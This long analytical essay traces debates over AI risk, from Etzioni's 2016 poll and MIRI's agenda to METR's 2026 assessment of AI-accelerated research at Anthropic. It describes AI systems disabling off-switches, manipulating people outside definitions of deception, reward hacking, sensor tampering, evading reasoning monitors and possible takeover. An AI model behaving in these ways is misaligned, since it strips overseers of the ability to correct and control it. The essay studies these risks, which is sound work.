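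Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected instead that the popular nightmare about AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", as quoted on Marginal Revolution. His objection is close to Karnofsky's argument for tool AI and has the same weakness, since people can choose to give an intelligent program the power to act.

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argued that an unsolved problem is not by itself a reason to delay AI. He distinguished problems that we can rationally expect to solve from those we can't. Engineers start most large projects with some problems unsolved. But Bostrom could accept this and still worry that the solution would come too late. He told the Oxford Martin School, "We may only ever get one shot at this," and if so, a solution that arrived a year after superintelligence would be useless.

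### Eighty fellows of the AAAI

Etzioni also thought that Bostrom had misrepresented expert opinion. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the poll gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) answered.

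| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He found that 92.5 per cent of the fellows did not expect superintelligence within that time, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

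Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was surprised to be counted among those who were not worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, while Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly. Dafoe and Russell did not mention that only 29 of the hundred most cited researchers had answered, far fewer than the eighty who answered Etzioni.

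They were right that the two polls agree about dates. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey typically gave a 50% chance of human-level AI only by 2050, and anyone who held that view in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Bostrom probably would have ticked it too.

Dafoe and Russell also joked that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would also overstate the poll's results. The options did not include "don't know", and a fellow who thought superintelligence possible but unlikely had no option that fit well. The third option covered everything from 2042 to the distant future.

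Their main point was that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as climate change does. The poll even gives some support to the argument about lead time. Six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by 2041, and some of the 54 who expected it later presumably saw a small chance of it coming sooner. If there is roughly a 7.5 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2041, and safety research will need 25 years, waiting until superintelligence looks near is a considerable risk.

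Dafoe and Russell also drew a warning from physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent scientist can quickly turn out to be wrong about his own field, but not how often this happens. The founders of AI had been just as wrong in the opposite direction when they expected human-level machines within a generation.

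In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his view that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Etzioni's poll is good evidence that leading researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. Some of the coverage had given the impression that they did, though Bostrom had never claimed this.

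## How beliefs about takeoff shaped the research agendas

People who agreed with Dafoe and Russell that safety research should start early still had to choose what to study, and that choice depended partly on how fast they expected takeoff to be. Suppose a superintelligent AI would have ten dangerous faults, and weaker systems would reveal eight of them. If takeoff lasts ten years, engineers can fix those eight as they appear and need theory in advance for only the other two. If it lasts a weekend, they need theory in advance for all ten because they won't have time to fix faults as they appear.

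The theory has to be ready before a sudden takeoff only if the first superintelligent system also determines the outcome. If that system could do only limited damage, people could learn from its failure and build a better one. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, because the two faults that weaker systems don't show could be the fatal ones.

### MIRI's 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's plan for technical research in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wrote that where mistakes can cost lives, "it is crucial that the theory come first".

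Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who know about this ideal understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of ideal reasoning for a machine that acts in the real world.

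They doubted that testing could replace this. In 2002 two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation without those computers. They argued that a much more intelligent system could find far stranger solutions once it left the laboratory.

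One problem they studied was how an AI can trust its own successor. They thought people would probably build a generally intelligent AI that then improved itself, so the result would depend on how well the first version judged its replacements. An AI can't check a successor by working out everything it will do, because then the successor would be no more intelligent than the AI checking it. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The natural argument is that the AI's own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on formal proof can't prove that its own reasoning is sound. It may be able to prove that a weaker system is sound, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system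 than the one before.

Preserving an AI's goals through repeated redesigns matters most in a fast takeoff. Suppose each redesign has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the goals intact. After 1,000 redesigns, the chance that they have survived is about 37 per cent. People can inspect and correct the results if each redesign takes a year, but if the AI makes all 1,000 in a week, they have to rely on its judgement.

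Soares and Fallenstein conceded that a real AI would mostly rely on uncertain reasoning instead of formal proof, but said that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early work on probabilistic logic. This suggests that the obstacles aren't limited to one kind of logic, but it doesn't show that the machines people actually build will face them.

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted an AI that accepts correction, a property they called corrigibility. Suppose programmers give an AI 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off first. It has a reason to disable the switch. If they give it 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they make the two outcomes equal, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to repair a broken switch. Penalties for deceiving people don't solve the problem, because the AI could look for ways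 to manipulate them that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the AI to reason as if it might be flawed in dangerous ways, but admitted that nobody knew how to write this down.

In a slow takeoff, engineers might see a weak AI try to stop them from switching it off, and then change the design. In a fast takeoff, they might have no chance to correct any version after the first one able to resist them.

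Belief in an intelligence explosion also shortened the list of problems for human researchers. Soares and Fallenstein thought early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the remaining safety research, so people needed to solve only the problems they couldn't safely delegate. Corrigibility was their clearest example, because people shouldn't rely on an AI that has reasons to deceive them to remove those reasons.

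Soares and Fallenstein did not rely on a date, and wrote that the research would help whether advanced AI systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". A reader who discussed MIRI's agenda on LessWrong doubted that useful theory could come before advanced AI. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Legg had raised a similar objection in 2008. Soares and Fallenstein's best answer was that they had already found specific unsolved questions, though that doesn't show that the answers would apply to whatever system came first.

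### Vases, bleach and the same radio

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) started from existing machine learning. The six researchers who wrote it worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Christiano and the three friends Karnofsky had consulted about timelines. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

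One of their five problems was side effects. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything the robot might damage. They could penalise every change to the room, but then the robot would try to stop other people from changing anything. It would be better to penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying something heavy.

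They also considered limiting how much influence the robot has. One standard measure of influence is how much information an agent's choices can transmit to its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit, since the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

Another problem was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one that earns points for using up cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues used the same evolved radio as Soares and Fallenstein. MIRI had used it to argue that testing isn't enough without theory, while Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many cases with common causes, which researchers could reproduce and study. They also covered an agent that tampers with the sensor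 that calculates its reward, much like Yudkowsky's example of AIXI and the reward button. So they kept some of the advocates' worries but described them in terms that machine-learning researchers already used.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside. It argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. It described MIRI's work as more philosophical and said it had not focused much on modern machine learning. The paper predicted that practical research would help with both short-term and long-term risks.

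"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed experiments. To study side effects, a researcher could give a simulated agent a simple task in a room full of vases, move the vases each time, and see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. A student could do this with ordinary software and publish the result without taking a position on the intelligence explosion. The 2015 open letter had made it respectable to worry about safety, and the paper gave researchers specific experiments to run.

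*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind, still used the list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to introduce the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of those problems with real cases, paying particular attention to difficulties that existing frameworks don't adequately address.

Amodei and colleagues made no forecast about takeoff. Their method is most useful if lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which is more likely when progress is gradual. But someone who expected a takeoff within hours could support the experiments as better than nothing, so the paper is poor evidence of what its authors expected.

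### Christiano's case for existing methods

In November 2016, Christiano argued that people might build AGI without any new idea about how intelligence works, by scaling up existing methods, above all reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. He called AGI built this way "prosaic" and put the chance of it at more than 10 per cent.

If Christiano was right, Ng's complaint that nobody could yet work productively on the problem had lost much of its force. He thought researchers already knew roughly what the system would look like, and that the remaining details mattered little at that stage. Researchers might work several times faster once they had the finished AI, but they didn't need it to begin.

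His other main reason was about timelines. Like Karnofsky, he thought AGI was more likely to use existing methods if it arrived soon. He also guessed that an hour of safety work done now was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later.

As a hypothetical example of how these two points combine, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives within 15 years, and that it otherwise arrives later. Suppose an early AGI has a 50 per cent chance of using existing methods, and a late one only 10 per cent. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 18 per cent, but with Christiano's factor of ten, it accounts for 39 per cent of the expected value of work done today. A researcher could therefore prioritise prosaic AGI while thinking it unlikely.

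Christiano thought AI could be dangerous even without a sudden leap. He imagined a company run entirely by a system that learns to maximise profit. The company could outcompete human-run companies at making things, influencing governments and extorting money. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the system's computers and reward. He thought people could probably handle this, but that the risk was still far too high, and would be higher if progress was surprisingly rapid. The scenario fits the slow takeoff he defined two years later, in which weaker systems transform the economy before stronger ones arrive.

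Some researchers at MIRI thought such systems were probably impossible to align. Yudkowsky argued that a system trained to do something mostly does it, but with odd flaws, and he saw no reason to expect a large system made of such parts to be safe. Christiano thought nobody could be confident that every possible method would fail. He added that strong evidence that alignment was impossible would be extremely important, because people would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

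### How much the forecasts decided

MIRI's changes of plan are the best evidence that forecasts affected the work. In 2016 half of MIRI's team started on a second agenda, set out in Taylor et al. (2016), which covered eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems. According to a comment in an online discussion of MIRI's fundraising, this agenda was for a fairly pessimistic case in which AGI would come soon and the systems would be not much more principled than deep learning. The next year, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff decided that shorter timelines were more likely than they had thought, partly because AI research had become more exciting and better funded. MIRI then moved its main effort to research that needed more engineers. It seems to have done so because it expected AGI sooner, since nothing suggests it had come to expect a slower takeoff.

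Researchers' training explains some of their choices. Amodei and colleagues mostly worked in machine-learning laboratories, and they proposed machine-learning experiments. But Soares had been a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI in 2014 (Khan, *Nate Soares*), and he went on to write about logic and decision theory. Christiano could do both kinds of work, so his stated reasons for choosing one deserve some weight. He had written a technical report for MIRI on reasoning under logical uncertainty, which the 2014 agenda cites. Filan (2021) reports that he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models.

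Research taste also shaped the agendas. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI said it wanted recruits who were "fairly close on research taste". An organisation that hires this way will tend to keep choosing similar problems even if its forecasts change. Soares and Fallenstein also looked for topics that others neglected. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out because many people already worked on it, a reason unrelated to takeoff.

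Money seems to have affected the amount of work more than its direction. Open Philanthropy supported both MIRI and OpenAI, so a researcher could find funding for either approach. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI calculated that $1.25 million would let it add staff about twice as quickly as $850,000, if hiring went well. These accounts come from people who were explaining themselves to donors and colleagues and had reason to make their choices sound more deliberate than they were.

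People who agree on timelines for AGI can still choose different work if they disagree about how hard alignment is. In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. By Christiano's argument, a timeline that short is a reason to work on existing methods, but MIRI turned to politics because it thought alignment was too hard to solve in the time left.

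### MIRI turns to advocacy

In 2018 MIRI decided to share less of its research by default, as it explained in its *2018 Update*. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up its views.

MIRI changed strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Policy and communications would probably now come before research, with the aim of an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its two main reasons were that it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. It had also found the public and politicians more receptive than it expected. At a US Senate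 forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

This is close to what Christiano had said should follow if aligning such systems proved infeasible. But he had asked for strong evidence, and MIRI's evidence was mostly that it and others had tried and made little progress. One commenter objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many with similar assumptions, and that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein. One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

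As part of its new strategy, MIRI set an objective in 2024 of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which went further than asking for regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. At the end of that year, MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which by then included much of its governance work.

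Funding doesn't explain the change. MIRI did not know how many of its earlier donors would pay for the new work, and its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. The large gifts came afterwards. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

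Meanwhile the experimental approach had moved into the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah had co-founded in 2021. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. He wants the United States and China to monitor advanced chips as they would nuclear material. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he would still allow AI for narrower purposes such as cancer research.

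Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once they could succeed, people would get no second chance. This argument depends only on there being a point beyond which failure is fatal, and some reason to think that what people learn before then won't be enough. It no longer depends on a takeoff in hours. Someone who shares Christiano's view could accept that such a point exists but reply that the systems just before it will be much like those just after it, so people can learn most of what they need from the earlier systems. Soares could answer, as Yudkowsky has, that a weak system's good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong.

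## How the early claims have turned out

The deadlines for several of the early claims have passed. The table gives a verdict, as of November 2026, on each claim by advocates and sceptics. "Open" means that the deadline is still ahead or that the deciding event has not happened.

| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Good, 1965 | Failed |
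| Superhuman intelligence no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Vinge, 1993 | Open |
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁷ operations a second between 2015 and 2024 | Bostrom, 1998 | Borne out |
| Neuroscience explains enough for the software by 2012 | Bostrom, 1998 | Failed |
| Superintelligence in the first third of the century | Bostrom, 1998, who gave it less than 50% | Open |
| Nanotechnology by 2010 | Yudkowsky, 1999 | Failed |
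| The institute's own seed AI surpasses people by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Singularity Institute, 2001 | Failed |
| A small team with little computing power sets off a sudden takeoff | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Open, with the evidence so far against it |
| Brain emulations come before other human-level AI | Hanson, 2008 | Open, with the evidence so far against it |
| Something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | Musk, 2014 | Untestable, because he didn't define "dangerous" |
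| Too early to work productively on AI safety | Ng, 2015 | Failed |
| Superintelligence is more than 25 years away, or will never come | 92.5% of the AAAI fellows polled in 2016 | Open until 2041 |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano, 2018 | Open |
| Superintelligence built without special care ends in disaster | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Untestable until one exists |

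Most of the clear failures are predictions with short deadlines, partly because few of the longer deadlines have passed. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed and current predictions was flawed for the same reason. Bostrom's date may prove as wrong as Good's, but it is still seven years away.

Bostrom's forecasts were accurate for hardware but not for software. Summit, an American supercomputer, passed 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018, within his range. But neuroscientists had not explained how the brain learns by 2012, and today's language models draw little on new discoveries about the cortex. The thirty-year period in Vinge's abstract ended in 2023 without any superhuman intelligence, though the more careful range he also gave could still prove right.

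In 2015, Ng saw no way to work productively on the problem. Within a year researchers were proposing experiments, and AI companies now test for some of the behaviour that worried the advocates. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that in some tests its new model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It is harder to say whether the earlier theoretical work was worth starting. The case for having started early is strong if superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and much weaker if it arrives in 2060.

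### Data centres instead of a basement

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario he defended against Hanson. The leading companies have instead trained their models with vast amounts of computation. One outside guess is that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train its Mythos model. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, which Bostrom took as his starting point, would have needed about 21 million years to perform that many operations.

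The same figure is more favorable to people who compared computers with brains. At Bostrom's higher estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations by the age of twenty, so training Mythos took only about 16 times as many. At his lower estimate, it took about 16,000 times as many. Yudkowsky would probably call the closer match a coincidence, and it may be one, since the two estimates are so far apart.

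Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed Yudkowsky's side of the debate in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Given the size of the genome, he found it plausible that about ten million lines of code could be enough to train a system with a person's abilities, but noted that computing power could still be the main bottleneck. He thought Hanson's emphasis on content and computing power fitted the previous decade better, although Hanson had also praised Cyc, which Garfinkel called a clear dead end. Hanson's brain emulations have not appeared, while a different kind of AI now writes software and mathematical proofs.

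A small team could still find a far cheaper method, but it would be competing with companies that already use AI in their research and whose revenue is growing quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

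This apparent acceleration could occur even if neither company's growth rate rose. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Revenue figures therefore can't show that AI is accelerating its own development.

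### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes on about half its attempts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) shortened their estimates of its doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. That raises the growth expected in a year from about 4.5-fold to as much as eightfold, but both rates are steady exponential growth, which doesn't require AI to improve itself. By August they thought forecasts from this trend had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

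The best evidence on self-improvement came from METR on 5 November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

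These figures are shaky. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

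Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would give rivals a road map for going faster. That reason makes sense for someone who fears a race, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also worry that METR depends on the company's cooperation.

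Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR did not find AI improving itself without people, and understood that it could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Researchers did describe "signs of life". This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it.

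An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, which a single measurement can't show. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also consider the possibility that this AI-driven figure was 1.2 in May. The extra speed from AI would then have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, which is compatible with very different futures.

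| Date | AI-driven pace if the extra speed grows by 0.5 every six months | If it grows 3.5-fold every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2026 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| May 2027 | 2.2 times | 3.5 times |
| November 2027 | 2.7 times | 9.6 times |

At the rate in the last column, Anthropic would make as much progress every five or six weeks as it used to make in a year. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment. So by November 2026 there was fair evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at one company, but no evidence that the process could sustain itself without people.

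METR's evidence on whether a takeoff would be local is also limited. If Anthropic doubled its pace while its rivals did not speed up, its lead would grow each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. That would be closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's. But METR examined only Anthropic, whose rivals may have equally fast unreleased models. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

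### An explosion in 2027?

Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

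Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR reported. They have not worked out where the model went wrong. Several of their new estimates start from Anthropic's figures, so the agreement among the estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. The forecast moved forward this much because of one heavily redacted report, and another report could move it back.

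The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

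Christiano's warning fits poorly with the slow takeoff he forecast in 2018, because he expected world output to grow much faster first, and it has not yet done so. If AIs could take control in 2027, Yudkowsky would have been right that regulation and other bottlenecks can keep the economy looking ordinary until very late.

### "There's No Fire Alarm"

Yudkowsky had argued in October 2017 that no event would make it clear to everyone that it was time to act. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. When two of the experimenters' assistants sat with a student and ignored it, only one student in ten reported it. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm was useful mainly because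 it lets people who may already have smelled smoke leave without looking foolish, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky thought there would be no clear signal that advanced AI was close, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Yudkowsky also recalled asking a panel of AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that programs would not score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs did so in 2019, after the two years were up, so the researcher was right, but by a much smaller margin than "very confident" suggests.

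The public warnings of 2023 count partly against Yudkowsky. In March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. The laboratories did not stop for six months, but after the May statement researchers could say in public that they feared extinction without looking foolish, which is what Yudkowsky thought an alarm was for.

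In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. METR's researchers were at Anthropic at the time and found the company moving at about double its old pace. Latané and Darley's smoke experiment doesn't explain this well. The students in it only had to stand up and report the smoke, but a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. An enforceable agreement could reduce that risk, but another warning probably wouldn't.

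The experiment does help explain the public's reaction, because to someone outside the field, researchers who warn of catastrophe and then go on making charts look rather like the assistants who ignored the smoke. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking a tech critic at a book talk why opponents of data centres had so little to do with people who fear extinction. The audience laughed. He thinks safety researchers are unconvincing partly because they describe the end of the world so calmly. One of his examples is Buck Shlegeris, who said there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally within a year.

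Warnings can also do harm. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who said AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and made governments covet the technology. DeepMind's meeting with Thiel lends this some support. Marcus also fears that false alarms will leave people unprepared for a real one. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the movement's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". That is too strong, since many of the predictions are still open, and Marcus wrote before METR's report.

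A quiet year would be only weak evidence of a false alarm, though few voters or journalists would treat it that way. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks Shlegeris's 20 per cent and a sceptic's 1 per cent are equally likely to be the right figure. After a year without disaster, she should give the sceptic's figure only about a 55 per cent chance of being right, because a quiet year was likely on either figure.

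### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel agreed that the danger deserved very serious attention, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time.

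Garfinkel's two clearest examples were the predictions about nanotechnology and the institute's seed AI. He also criticised Yudkowsky's confidence in a sudden, local takeoff. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, but Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had gaps too large to justify such a number.

Another example was Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. Yudkowsky featured such arguments prominently in a 2016 talk on why advanced AI would pursue goals. Critics including the safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour maximises something, even if only the "value" of behaving that way. The theorem alone therefore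 doesn't show that an AI will seek resources or resist being switched off.

Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples to show a particular kind of bias, and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. But a list of misses can't show how often someone is wrong, because that also depends on how many predictions they made.

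Critics also objected that the examples were old. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the forecast about nanotechnology, and on his website he disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. In his 2021 dialogue on timelines, he had brought up his old dates himself and said he disliked people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast still mattered because, like the later one, it predicted near-certain doom from a technology expected soon.

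One of Garfinkel's charges against Yudkowsky depended on a loose reading of Yudkowsky's exchange with Hanson. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel's footnote quotes Yudkowsky saying that this "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, after some years of building up the AI. Garfinkel replied, reasonably, that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction.

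Commenters disagreed about what deference is for. One called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and said that scoring people on their records rewards those who never say anything bold. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure, then gives it 30 per cent of the weight and everyone else's 70 per cent, reaches 20.5 per cent (0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10). That only about doubles the value of the research to her, which he thought would seldom change a decision in so uncertain a field.

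Another commenter answered that the numbers can matter far more than this. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic has value only in the one case in 10,000 where AI does not, compared with half of cases if the risk from AI is 50 per cent. A funder dividing money between the two causes therefore needs to know how far to trust Yudkowsky's figure, while a student looking for ideas to study has little need to.

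Garfinkel had thought there was about a 50 per cent chance he would want to correct something in the post. He later added links to a clarification by Shah about coherence arguments and to his own reflections on what the post had got right and wrong. In the comments he accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but said that how much weight to give his probabilities was a separate question. Computing power has remained central, as Garfinkel said, but his doubts about a sudden takeoff look less secure than they did in 2022.

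### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

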